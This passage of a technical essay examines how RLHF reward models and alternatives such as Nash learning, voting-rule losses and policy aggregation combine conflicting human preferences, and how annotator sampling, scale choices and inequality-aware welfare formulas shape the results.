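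Halpern and colleagues describe a repair by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, which gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. It represents each response as a point in a space where similar texts are close together. The weight $w(y)$ is the probability that a point drawn uniformly from this space lies nearer to $y$ than to any other candidate. The trainer then minimises

$$-\sum_{y \neq y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y \text{ preferred to } y')\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

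where the last term discourages very large rewards. If the list, the warning and the refusal each represent a third of the space, four copies of the warning get a weight of one twelfth each. Together they count as much as a single warning did, and B regains its lead.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a near-copy barely changes the rewards if people's preferences change gradually across the space. That condition is hard to meet, because a single "not" can reverse the meaning of medical advice while leaving most of the text the same. The choice of space also affects which answer wins. If refusals filled only a tenth of it, the weights would put A ahead regardless of the number of copies. The repair makes the outcome stable, but the trainer still has to decide how much each kind of answer should count.

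### Reversing a unanimous preference

Voters in an election rank all the candidates, but a reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared. It scores features that responses share, so their rewards can't be set independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward fitted this way can rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator. This couldn't happen if each response had its own reward, because the fitted rewards would then follow the Borda count, which respects unanimous preferences.

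A version of their example has two features, detail and warmth. Two thirds of the annotators value both equally. The rest want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth. Everyone compares responses P, Q and R, and the trainer fits a reward that is a weighted sum of the two features.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Larger group's score | Smaller group's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
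| P | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 1.41 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.94 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| S (not in the data) | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.9 | 0.42 |

The annotators split two to one on every pair, so the best fit makes the gap between P and Q equal to the gap between Q and R. P and Q differ only by one unit of detail, so that unit accounts for all of the first gap. Q and R differ by one unit of detail and one of warmth. The unit of detail already accounts for all of the second gap, so warmth gets a weight of zero. Response S is slightly warmer and slightly less detailed than R. Both groups prefer S to R, but S gets a lower reward because it is less detailed and its warmth adds nothing.

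Adding a comparison between R and S to the data might not help. If R and S are similar enough, ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, and correcting the error would worsen the fit on the disputed pairs. Ge and colleagues show that this can happen with the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses.

A more flexible reward model does not necessarily prevent this failure. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat written principles as the voters, so the failure is that a less helpful and more toxic response can get the higher reward. They proved that this can still happen with polynomials of any fixed degree and, given suitable limits on the network's parameters, with neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width above one. They conjecture that it can also happen with transformers, the type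 of network behind modern language models.

These proofs show that bad datasets exist but don't show that they are common. The counterexamples also use more responses as the reward model gets bigger. For polynomials of degree 10, the construction uses 112 carefully placed responses. No one has measured how often a large reward model contradicts a unanimous preference in practice.

Hollender and Kraiczy had more success with changing the data. They restored unanimity for weighted-sum rewards by assuming that comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and that the two responses are the same distance apart in every comparison. The second condition is easy to impose by rescaling. It matters because P and R differ greatly in their features while R and S barely differ, so the fit is far more sensitive to the first pair. Covering every direction evenly is harder and may require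 new comparisons.

### Cycles that no reward can fit

Majority preferences can also form a cycle, as they did in two of the elections described earlier, but rewards can't reproduce one because they give each response a single number. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses, where the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in two thirds of comparisons. To match those shares, each response would need a reward $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) higher than the one it beats. Around the cycle, these gaps would add up to about 2.08, but they have to add up to zero because the cycle ends at the response where it began.

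The best fit gives all three options the same reward and predicts that either option in a pair is equally likely to be preferred. Small chance differences in training then determine what the policy does. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues used standard RLHF to train their small model on a three-way cycle of preferences among colours, it learned to name green every time, although green had no more support than the others.

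It is less clear how often cycles occur. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Liu and colleagues that the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the pool of annotators grows. But a large pool can't be enough by itself, because with three responses and completely random rankings, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9% however many people vote. Cycles become nearly certain only when there are also many responses, which is realistic for generated text. Real opinions are less random than that, though, and a cycle among mediocre responses does no harm if some other response beats them all.

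A reward model can also hide a cycle if it represents different responses as the same. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and the other from majorities that no single ranking can match. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and human verdicts on chatbot dialogues, the first part shrank and the second grew as the model's representation of the items became finer. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

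In that last finding, the total probably rose because the fit was imperfect. A finer representation can reproduce any reward that a coarser one allows, so with a perfect fit the total could never rise. The growth of the second part is more informative, because it means that as reward models improve, a larger share of the remaining error will come from disagreement between people.

### Choosing a policy without a reward

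One reply to these problems is to skip the reward and choose a policy directly from the comparisons. Let $M(y,y')$ be the majority margin, the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$ minus the share who prefer $y'$ to $y$. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution $p^*$ over responses that no other distribution $q$ beats on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*,\; y' \sim q}\big[M(y,y')\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } q.$$

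If one response beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. If the majorities form a cycle, the lottery picks among the responses at random, with probabilities set by the margins. In the election with 23 voters described earlier, A beat B by one vote, B beat C by three and C beat A by seven. The lottery therefore picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C, the Borda winner, with only 1/11. With these probabilities, it ties on average with each candidate.

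Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to whole policies. It looks for

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a random person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. In practice, the model generates responses that compete against its own earlier ones, and training makes the winners more likely. Trainers usually add a KL penalty. Without it, and with a fixed set of responses to one prompt, the solution is the maximal lottery. Among methods that see only anonymous comparisons of this kind, it also comes close to the best possible worst-case guarantee on welfare.

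Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a second copy of their model with a method from this family. This copy named the majority's favourite colour whether or not the third colour was present, and in the cycle it named each colour about a third of the time. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change how a maximal lottery divides probability among different answers, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change it, however close they are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the links between alignment and social choice appear only in preprints and are not settled practice.

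This reply has a serious drawback for a trainer who wants a compromise between groups. Suppose the 60% and the 40% in the pet example are two groups, and each accepts its top two responses. B is the only response that both accept. Nash learning always produces A, the smaller group's last choice, while ordinary RLHF produces B if the pool contains enough refusals. In this case, following majorities more faithfully moves the policy away from consensus. Nash learning also yields no rewards, so the trainer can't use it to measure a policy's distance from a target set.

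### Losses that follow other voting rules

Trainers who want to keep the reward model can change the loss instead. Ge and colleagues proposed a version of Copeland's rule that chooses only among rankings consistent with every unanimous preference. The chosen ranking agrees with all the pairwise majorities whenever the reward model can represent such a ranking. However, the rule requires a search over rankings and is not a smooth loss of the kind used to train neural networks.

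An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, designed smooth losses for this purpose. Their version of the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements, gives each comparison a loss of

$$\sigma\Big(-\frac{r(y^+) - r(y^-)}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $y^+$ is the response that the annotator preferred. As $\tau$ shrinks, this approaches 1 when the reward ranks the pair wrongly and 0 when it ranks it correctly, so the total counts disagreements. The Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, keeps growing as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. In the pet example, the ranking A, B, C has 0.8 disagreements per person, compared with 1.0 for B, A, C, so the Kemeny loss puts A first. The cap has a cost in training. When the model is confidently wrong, the loss is almost flat and gives little push towards the right answer.

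An and colleagues also offer a "soft Copeland" loss, but their proof does not show that it yields Copeland rankings. They prove that, for a single pair considered alone, minimising the loss gives the majority's choice the higher reward. They acknowledge that the Bradley–Terry loss has the same property, yet that loss still produces Borda rankings when the same rewards must fit many pairs. Summed over all pairs, with its strongest cap and little regularisation, the soft Copeland loss favours the ranking that disagrees with the fewest comparisons. This is Kemeny's ranking, which may differ from Copeland's.

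Their experiments used five to nine simulated alternatives, with a separate reward for each, and no language model. The new losses recovered the intended winners more often than Bradley–Terry did, though soft Copeland was unreliable near ties. It is unknown whether these results hold in a large network that must generalise. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, which An and Du also wrote, warns that such soft constraints may fail silently.

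Every loss involves a choice between aggregation rules, because Arrow's theorem applies to any method that combines several rankings into one. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether a method should follow every majority, since the result then flips completely when support for one side passes 50%.

### One reward for each group

Fitting a separate reward for each group removes the vote between groups. In the pet example, the larger group's reward would rank A, B, C and the smaller group's would rank B, C, A. The trainer could then decide openly, through target sets or a welfare formula, whether B's broad acceptability should outweigh A's majority. Copies of one response would no longer shift the balance between the groups unnoticed. This approach requires the trainer to know which group each annotator belongs to.

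Each group's reward still depends on a vote among its members. Suppose the annotators in the example all belong to one group, such as the pet owners of one country. The group's reward would rank B first because of how the 40% voted, or A first if the sampler produced few refusals. Under the consensus goal, that ranking would be treated as the group's settled view and protected as firmly as a unanimous one.

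Smaller groups contain less disagreement but also supply fewer comparisons, so splitting them further soon makes the rewards unreliable. A trainer can still check a group for hidden splits. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a method that estimates a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which, and it detected where the two criteria conflicted. If the method produced a wide distribution when applied to one group's comparisons, that would suggest the group doesn't have a single view.

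When a group agrees completely, its comparisons don't determine how far apart the rewards should be. If every member always prefers A to B and B to C, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gaps between rewards grow, so no finite set of rewards is best. The rewards that enter the welfare formula therefore keep the group's ranking, but the gaps between them depend largely on when training stops or how strongly it penalises large rewards.

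## Can satisfaction be compared between groups?

Both goals compare one group's numbers with another's. In the two-group example, the formulas treat a shortfall of 0.25 in harmlessness as equal to a shortfall of 0.25 in humour. People's comparisons of responses give little support for this, because these comparisons don't determine the zero point of each reward scale, and they determine its unit only if the trainer makes an assumption about how noisy people's choices are.

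### Arbitrary zeros and units

Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change the Bradley–Terry model's predictions. Each prompt has its own unknown constant, because people compare only responses to the same prompt. When trainers average a policy's rewards over a fixed mix of prompts, these constants shift every policy's average by the same amount.

The unit is a subtler problem. Suppose response A is better than response B by the same amount for the members of two groups. The annotators in one group work in a hurry and pick A 73% of the time, while those in the other read carefully and pick it 95% of the time. The fitted gap between A and B is 1 for the hasty group and about 3 for the careful one. In general, if the members of group $n$ choose with probability $\sigma\big(\eta_n(u(y) - u(y'))\big)$, where $u$ is their utility and $\eta_n$ measures how steadily they pick what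 they value more, a perfect fit gives

$$r^{(n)}(y) = \eta_n\, u(y) + b_n$$

for some unknown $b_n$. The comparisons reveal steadiness multiplied by strength of feeling, and never the two separately. Ordinary training sets every $\eta_n$ to 1, which makes careful people look like people with strong feelings.

Sen's framework implies that moving the zero point of one group's scale can reverse the max-min ranking of two outcomes, and that changing the scale's unit can reverse their ranking by sum. The table also includes the product. It again compares the outcomes (1, 9) and (4, 4), changing one group's scale at a time.

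| Change | Outcomes | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 9) and (4, 4) | Unequal wins, 10 to 8 | Equal wins, 16 to 9 | Equal wins, 4 to 1 |
| Add 10 to the first group's scores | (11, 9) and (14, 4) | Unequal wins, 20 to 18 | Unequal wins, 99 to 56 | Unequal wins, 9 to 4 |
| Halve the second group's scores | (1, 4.5) and (4, 2) | Equal wins, 6 to 5.5 | Equal wins, 8 to 4.5 | Equal wins, 2 to 1 |

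("Unequal" means the outcome that began as (1, 9).) Moving the zero of one group's scale reverses the ranking by product as well as the ranking by max-min. Changing the unit doesn't affect the ranking by product, because halving a group's scores halves both products. The max-min ranking also stays the same after the halving in this example, but it doesn't in general. Neither kind of change has to show up in the comparisons. For example, a group with halved utilities and doubled steadiness makes the same choices.

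### Units act as hidden weights

In Xiong and Singh's framework, all groups share the reward for each objective, so the trainer has to decide whether a point of harmlessness is worth a point of humour. Suppose the humour reward model gave every response twice its present score, and the humour group's threshold doubled to match. Nobody's wishes would have changed, and the same policies would be available. But if $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the shortfalls in harmlessness and humour in the original units, the trainer would now minimise

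$$s_1^2 + (2s_2)^2 \quad \text{with} \quad s_1 + s_2 = 0.5.$$

The solution is $s_1 = 0.4$ and $s_2 = 0.1$, which moves the consensus policy from (0.75, 0.75) to (0.6, 0.9) in the original units. If we minimise the largest shortfall instead, we get about (0.67, 0.83), so this rule also depends on the units.

A trainer using the aggregation goal at $q = 1$ could cancel the change by giving the humour group a quarter of the other group's weight. The consensus formula has no weights to adjust. Whoever chose the scale of the humour scores has in effect weighted the groups, even though the formula looks neutral between them.

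Moving the zero of the reward scale does no harm in this example if the thresholds move with it, but even then it can change whether a group that combines several objectives accepts a policy. The group that weights harmlessness and humour equally, with $p = 0$ and a threshold of 1, narrowly refused a policy with rewards of 1.6 and 0.6, because their geometric mean is 0.98. If both rewards and the threshold rise by 1, the geometric mean is 2.04 and the threshold is 2, so the group accepts the same policy.

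### Measuring from a baseline policy

Xiong and Singh acknowledge that comparisons leave the zero open, and their theory supplies one. They assume a known baseline policy $\pi_0$ and a constant $C$ such that, for every objective $i$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[r_i(x,y)\big] = C.$$

This gives the scores a meaning, because a policy that scores above $C$ improves on the baseline. A group could then state its threshold as the improvement it wants, which is easier to think about than a bare number.

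But using the same $C$ for every objective treats the baseline as equally good at all of them. Suppose the two groups set their thresholds of 1 on scales where the baseline scores 0.5 for harmlessness and 0.1 for humour. Setting both baseline scores to 0.3 lowers every harmlessness score by 0.2 and raises every humour score by 0.2. If the thresholds stay at 1, the consensus policy moves to (0.95, 0.55) on the old scales. Under aggregation at $q = 1$, the policy moved that far only when a 90% majority favoured harmlessness.

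The size of $C$ also matters. In a version of Xiong and Singh's algorithm that trains without reward models, $C$ directly enters the estimate of a policy's expected rewards. Raising $C$ by 0.25 would lift the estimate for the consensus policy from (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 1), so both groups would count as satisfied even though the model had not changed.

The baseline condition does not convert the scores to a common unit. In the experiments, the scores came from three ready-made reward models, two from one publisher and one from another, so there is no reason to expect one point on the humour scale to equal one point on the harmlessness scale.

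Some of the scores were also negative, and a power mean at $p = 0.5$ isn't defined for negative numbers. One of the methods that Xiong and Singh compared with their own trains a policy directly on the power mean of the rewards, so they replaced negative rewards with zero for that method. It came last of four in nine out of ten weightings of the objectives. With equal weights on harmlessness and humour, it finished 1.97 from the target set, while the projection method finished 0.72 away. Xiong and Singh suggest that the replacement itself caused the poor results. Two responses with negative rewards both score zero after the replacement, so the reward no longer steers training towards the better one.

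They go too far in calling the replacement "the only reasonable approach". Adding a constant to every reward would also have removed the negative numbers, although the choice of constant would have changed what the power mean favours. The result partly reflects where the zero happened to fall, so it is weak evidence against direct aggregation. The projection method can at least measure the distance from a vector with negative entries to the target set, but where that set lies depends on the same zero.

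### Different populations, same data

Even if everyone had the same zero, unit and steadiness, we couldn't tell from pooled comparisons which response gives more total satisfaction. Suppose everyone prefers A to B by 0.2. With $\eta = 1$, A wins 55% of comparisons. Now suppose three quarters of people prefer A by 1 and the rest prefer B by 5. A again wins 55%, because the majority picks it 73% of the time and the minority almost never does. But average satisfaction is 0.2 higher with A in the first population and 0.5 higher with B in the second.

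Halpern and colleagues explain that such pairs of populations exist whenever the curve that turns utility differences into choice probabilities is not a straight line. The logistic curve flattens out for large differences, so the data would barely change if the minority preferred B by 50 instead of 5.

Pooled comparisons also lack information needed by formulas that take account of inequality. In Halpern and colleagues' example, one response gives everybody a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The average utilities are equal, but the product of utilities is higher for the first response. People split evenly between the two. They would also split evenly if both responses gave everybody 2, because they would choose at random. The pooled data can't distinguish the divided population from the indifferent one, although only the divided one contains people who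 need protecting. Labelling each comparison with the annotator's group reveals divisions between groups but not within them.

### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much this ignorance can reduce average utility. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. They allow unlimited comparisons and assume that everyone has utilities between 0 and 1 and the same steadiness $\eta$.

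If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}.$$

Nash learning, which picks the policy that no other policy beats on average, achieves exactly this number. The worst case for RLHF without a KL limit lies somewhere between this number and its square. For large $\eta$, it is at least about twice that of Nash learning.

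| $\eta$ | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst case for Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because inconsistent choices help show how strong a preference is. Someone who wavers between two responses probably doesn't care much which one they get. If people always pick the response they like slightly better, their choices show only which one they prefer.

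The proof of the lower bound relies on a small minority with a lot at stake. With $\eta = 10$, suppose 4.8% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Every comparison then splits almost exactly evenly, so no method can identify the special response from the data except by chance. Yet that response has an average utility of 0.048, five times that of any other. The low-income students who need the grant information are in a similar position, except that they do show up as a minority in the data.

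RLHF can do far worse when a KL limit keeps the policy near the starting model. A version of Gölz and colleagues' construction with $\eta = 10$ has three responses, X, Y and Z. Almost everyone values Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0, but one person in 5,000 values Y at 1 and the others at 0. Suppose Z appears in the comparison data more than 21,000 times as often as X or Y. The rewards of X and Y depend almost entirely on how often they beat Z. Both nearly always lose, but the few people who value Y make it win slightly more often (0.025% of the time, against 0.022% for X), so Y gets the higher reward. If the starting model almost never produces Z, the KL limit prevents training from changing that, and the policy shifts towards Y instead of X. Average utility falls from about 0.1 to 0.0002, a factor of 500. Gölz and colleagues prove that this factor can grow exponentially with $\eta$, and that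 it has no limit if the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in all these cases.

This construction needs an extreme mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how well RLHF would do if the two matched. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study the mismatch using a version of RLHF that clips the rewards, and in their subtitle they call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". That seems the right correction to the exponential result, which is more a warning about where trainers get their comparisons than a judgment of RLHF as people ordinarily use it.

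Distortion also depends on features of people's utilities that their choices don't reveal. If everyone's utilities in the lower-bound example were higher by 1, people would make the same choices, but the special response would be only 1.04 times as good as the others. Limiting everyone's utility to 1 is also a comparison between people, because it caps how much anyone can have at stake.

Brodkey and colleagues point out that the guarantee for Nash learning also covers only the population's average, not each subgroup's. They give a method that achieves the same bound for every group at once, provided that the model knows which groups a user belongs to and can tailor its answers accordingly. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training. For each of six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise,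 they divided the average rating under the group's best fixed mix of coffees by the average rating under the trained policy. For the worst-served group, this ratio averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Picking a coffee at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning left some group worse off than random choice would have.

Each of these ratios compares a group's satisfaction with the highest it could have had, so the groups don't need a common unit, though each group's scale does need a zero point. Trainers of a single shared policy can't use the method, but they could report the same ratio.

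### Asking people for more

Asking each person to judge two similar pairs can show how strongly people feel. The pairs must be different, because someone who sees the same pair again may remember the first answer. In both of the earlier populations, A wins 55% of comparisons, and we assume that a person's errors on the two pairs are independent. If everyone has the same weak preference for A, a person's two answers agree about 51% of the time. In the divided population, they agree about 70% of the time, because people with strong preferences are more likely to answer the same way twice.

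*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) makes this idea precise by modelling each person's utility as a weighted sum of known features of a response, with weights that vary from person to person. In this model, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest total utility. This doesn't contradict Gölz and colleagues, who put no such structure on people's utilities. But one comparison per person can't show how widely the weights vary, so it isn't enough for a formula that takes inequality into account. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, as is a single graded comparison, in which the person also indicates how much better one response is.

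Collecting several comparisons from each person takes only a little more of the annotators' time, but the trainer also has to record which answers came from the same person, which many datasets don't do, and use a training method that takes this into account. Gölz and colleagues show that, however many comparisons each person gives, their lower bound still applies to any method that gives little probability to a response that loses to every other by majority. RLHF and Nash learning are both such methods, so more comparisons from the same people won't help a trainer who still pools them.

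Halpern and colleagues describe two other sources of information. If annotators choose the best of three responses instead of the better of two, a trainer can, under suitable assumptions, recover essentially everything about how utilities vary, though annotators then have 50% more to read for each judgment. Response time can also indicate how strongly annotators feel, and software can record it without any extra effort from them. This signal is rough for long texts, because an annotator may be slow when the choice was close, when a response was difficult, or when they took a break.

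None of this fully solves the problem of units. Asking people the same question repeatedly measures how consistent they are, but a careful annotator with mild preferences is also consistent. The trainer can treat consistency as strength of feeling only by assuming that everyone answers with equal care.

### Putting everyone on the same scale

Trainers can instead impose a common scale. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, start from the observation that doubling one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest total, although that person's own favourite policy stays the same. One remedy is to rescale each person's expected reward $J$ to run from 0 for their worst policy to 1 for their best:

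$$\frac{J - J_{\text{worst}}}{J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{worst}}}.$$

This removes every arbitrary zero and unit. In the two-group example, doubling the humour scores would no longer have any effect.

It also removes differences in how much people have at stake. When there are only two responses, each person's favourite gets 1 and the other gets 0, so adding up the scores is the same as counting votes. The students who need the grant information would lose to the richer majority, as they did under a single pooled reward.

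The rescaled scores also depend on responses that nobody would choose. If the only outcomes are (1, 9) and (4, 4), rescaling gives (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the sums tie. Adding a third outcome, (1, −1), extends the second group's range down to −1, so its utility of 4 becomes 0.5 instead of 0, and (4, 4) wins by 1.5 to 1. A language model can produce almost arbitrarily bad texts, and the trainer would have to decide which of them set the bottom of the scale.

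### Learning the formula from past decisions

Xiong and Singh suggest learning the exponent $p$ from people's preferences, following work by Pardeshi and colleagues on recovering a welfare function from a decision-maker's past choices. For two groups with equal weights, an official who picks (4, 4) over (1, 9) has a $p$ below 0.5. If the same official picks (1, 9) over (3, 3), $p$ must be above 0. A few dozen such decisions could be enough to estimate $p$ closely.

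This moves the choice of $p$ from the trainer to somebody with a record of such decisions, which may make the choice more legitimate. It doesn't solve the problem of comparing the groups' scales, because the estimate of $p$ depends on them. If every utility in both decisions were higher by 10, the same choices would imply a $p$ between about −3.2 and −0.9, and the official would seem to care much more about inequality. The method also copies the official's mistakes, including any habit of overlooking a particular group.

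### Ranking policies instead of scoring them

Alamdari and colleagues' main proposal is to replace scores with each person's ranking of the possible policies, which stays the same if the zero or unit of that person's scores changes. Nobody can list infinitely many policies in order, so they define a policy's rank for a person as the share of all policies that are no better for that person. They calculate this share as a volume in the space of policies.

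Voting rules can then be used to choose a policy. A version of the Borda count picks the policy with the highest total rank, while a rule called max-quantile fairness picks the one whose lowest rank is as high as possible. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives everyone a rank of at least $1/e$, or about 37%, and that no higher figure can be guaranteed.

Even with ranks, the trainer has to choose between maximising the total and maximising the minimum. Suppose 80% of people want one response and 20% want another. The Borda version always gives the majority's favourite. Max-quantile fairness gives each response half the time, regardless of the groups' sizes or how much either group cares. Both rules also assume that a given rank is worth the same to everyone, so they still compare satisfaction between people.

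Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules in a simulation where an inspector can visit only one of five warehouses at a time, and different people care about different warehouses. They gave each person's losses a random scale. When five people each cared about one warehouse, an inspector maximising the total reward almost ignored one of them. The Gini index of the rescaled rewards, which is 0 when everybody does equally well, was 0.44 for the total, 0.29 for max-min, and 0.02 for both the Borda version and max-quantile fairness. The set-up made these large gaps likely, because the random scales carried no meaning and the Gini index was calculated after removing them. If a person's larger losses had reflected greater harm, favouring that person would have been right.

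The simulation had 243 possible states, and it isn't clear that the approach would suit a language model. Finding the policy that is the favourite of the most people is computationally intractable, even approximately. Max-quantile fairness is easier to compute, but it requires estimating volumes in a space with a dimension for every possible response. In such a space, ranks also barely distinguish a mediocre policy from an excellent one. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 possible responses, and a person values half of them at 1 and the rest at 0. Nearly all policies mix good and bad responses about equally, so a policy with an expected utility of 0.52 outranks more than 99.99% of them. Raising its expected utility to the maximum of 1 would improve its rank by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

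## Do the people polled speak for the groups?

Trainers have to find out what each group wants before they can score or rank policies. They can't ask every member, so they ask a sample of annotators and treat the answers as the group's. Pollsters face the same problem, and survey methodology offers ways to judge how far to trust such a sample.

### From a sample to a population

A sampling frame is the list from which a sample comes. Election pollsters might use a register of addresses. People who collect judgments for AI training have mostly used online work platforms, and Conitzer and colleagues list Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge. Someone who has never joined the platform cannot be selected, however many members the trainer recruits.

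Many people on the list then don't answer. Lafférs et al. (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, give response rates of 33.4% in person and 37.7% online for the 2024 American National Election Studies, a major academic survey. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) describes a survey on Prolific, a platform that many researchers use. It invited 6,032 eligible people, of whom 1,260 started and 1,201 finished. (Some of the others may have found the survey already full.)

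Non-response biases a survey when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose 20% of a group responds and 60% of the respondents prefer the funnier of two replies, but only 45% of the non-respondents would. The true figure for the whole group is 48%, so the survey result is 12 points too high. Inviting ten times as many people would leave the error unchanged.

Weighting can correct some imbalances. If a group makes up 20% of the population but only 50 of 1,000 respondents, each of the 50 gets a weight of 4 and everyone else a weight of about 0.84. This makes the result less precise, because it depends heavily on 50 people. The weighted sample is about as informative as a balanced one of 680. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of public attitudes, had this problem in India and South Africa, where large weights on a small group of less educated respondents increased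 the margins of error.

Weighting also requires the trainer to know how respondents differ from everyone else. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) had the field, publication record and career length of every scientist contacted, so it could estimate each one's chance of answering and weight the responses accordingly. Even this works only if respondents think like non-respondents who match them on those three traits. Weighting also cannot recover the views of a group with no respondents. *CBDC Stress Test in a Dual-Currency Setting* (2025), which is about digital currency, gives the example of a technology survey with no elderly rural respondents.

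Sampling error remains even when everyone answers, because a different random sample would have given a slightly different result. For a share $p$ estimated from $n$ people, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, collected ratings from 1,095 people, of whom 138 were Black. If each person had given one verdict and opinion split evenly, the margin of error would be 3 points for the whole sample, 8.3 points for the Black participants, and about 9 points for a comparison between them and the 748 White participants. Each person rated five responses, which helps, but five answers from one person give less information about a group than one answer from each of five people. The formula also assumes a random sample of the population,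 so for volunteers on a platform it leaves out errors from the sampling frame and from non-response.

### Why max-min depends on the worst-measured group

A size-weighted average gives a small group little weight, so an error in measuring that group has little effect on the result. A max-min rule depends only on the lowest score, which often belongs to the group with the noisiest measurement.

Suppose a policy satisfies exactly 60% of the members of each of five groups, and the trainer surveys 1,000 people in each of four groups but only 50 in the fifth. Each group would have a 20% chance of scoring lowest if the samples were the same size, but with these samples the fifth group scores lowest about 41% of the time, and its score is then on average more than six points too low. The trainer would then change the policy to help a group that was no worse off than the others. The fifth group also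 has a 41% chance of scoring highest, so if it really were the worst served, the trainer could easily miss it.

Raising $q$ in the aggregation goal has a similar effect. The consensus goal has no weights that a trainer could lower for a poorly measured group. If 50 people's answers put that group's threshold 0.3 too high, the policy moves as far as it would if the group really demanded that much.

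The obvious remedy is to survey more people from small groups than their share of the population would call for. To get a margin of error of 3 percentage points for every group, a trainer needs about 1,070 people from each, whether the group has a hundred thousand members or a hundred million.

### Who supplies the ratings

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is one of the more careful attempts to broaden the pool of people polled. The researchers recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. They matched the British and American samples to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies to stop the countries with the most active workers from dominating the sample.

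All the participants were English speakers on Prolific, and Kirk and colleagues say the sample still leans White, Western and educated. The two national samples needed at least 300 people each. In a sample of 300, a group that makes up a tenth of the country would have about 30 members, so results for that group would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

Kirk and colleagues also measured how the choice of participants affects everyone else. They repeatedly drew small panels from the national samples, let each panel pick its favourite of the 21 models, and checked how well that model suited the rest of the sample. Panels of 10 were more likely than panels of 100 to pick a model that people liked less. In the American data, panels of 100 men chose worse for the population than mixed panels of 100. A trainer who looked only at the average would have preferred panels of 100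 White people, which seemed to choose slightly better than mixed panels for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't White.

Even the most popular model in the American sample left many people unsatisfied. It had a 45% chance of being a given participant's favourite among the four or fewer models they saw.

Later projects have recruited more people. Ali and colleagues cite Community Alignment, a 2025 project of 15,000 people in five countries. It found that preferences varied far less across 21 leading models than across people. Better recruitment can't solve this problem, because annotators can choose only among the responses they see. If every model writes much the same reply, even a perfectly representative sample will appear to agree.

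### How ratings differ between groups

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 participants on Prolific between September 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 563 lived in the United States, 525 lived in Germany, and seven didn't say. Each participant rated five responses on five qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy.

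The reported differences are changes in odds, which sound larger than the corresponding changes in probability. The last column shows each difference in terms of probability, assuming the comparison group had an even chance of giving the higher rating.

| Group | Compared with | Quality | Change in odds of a higher rating | Chance, against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | −18% | 45% |
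| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | +28% | 56% |
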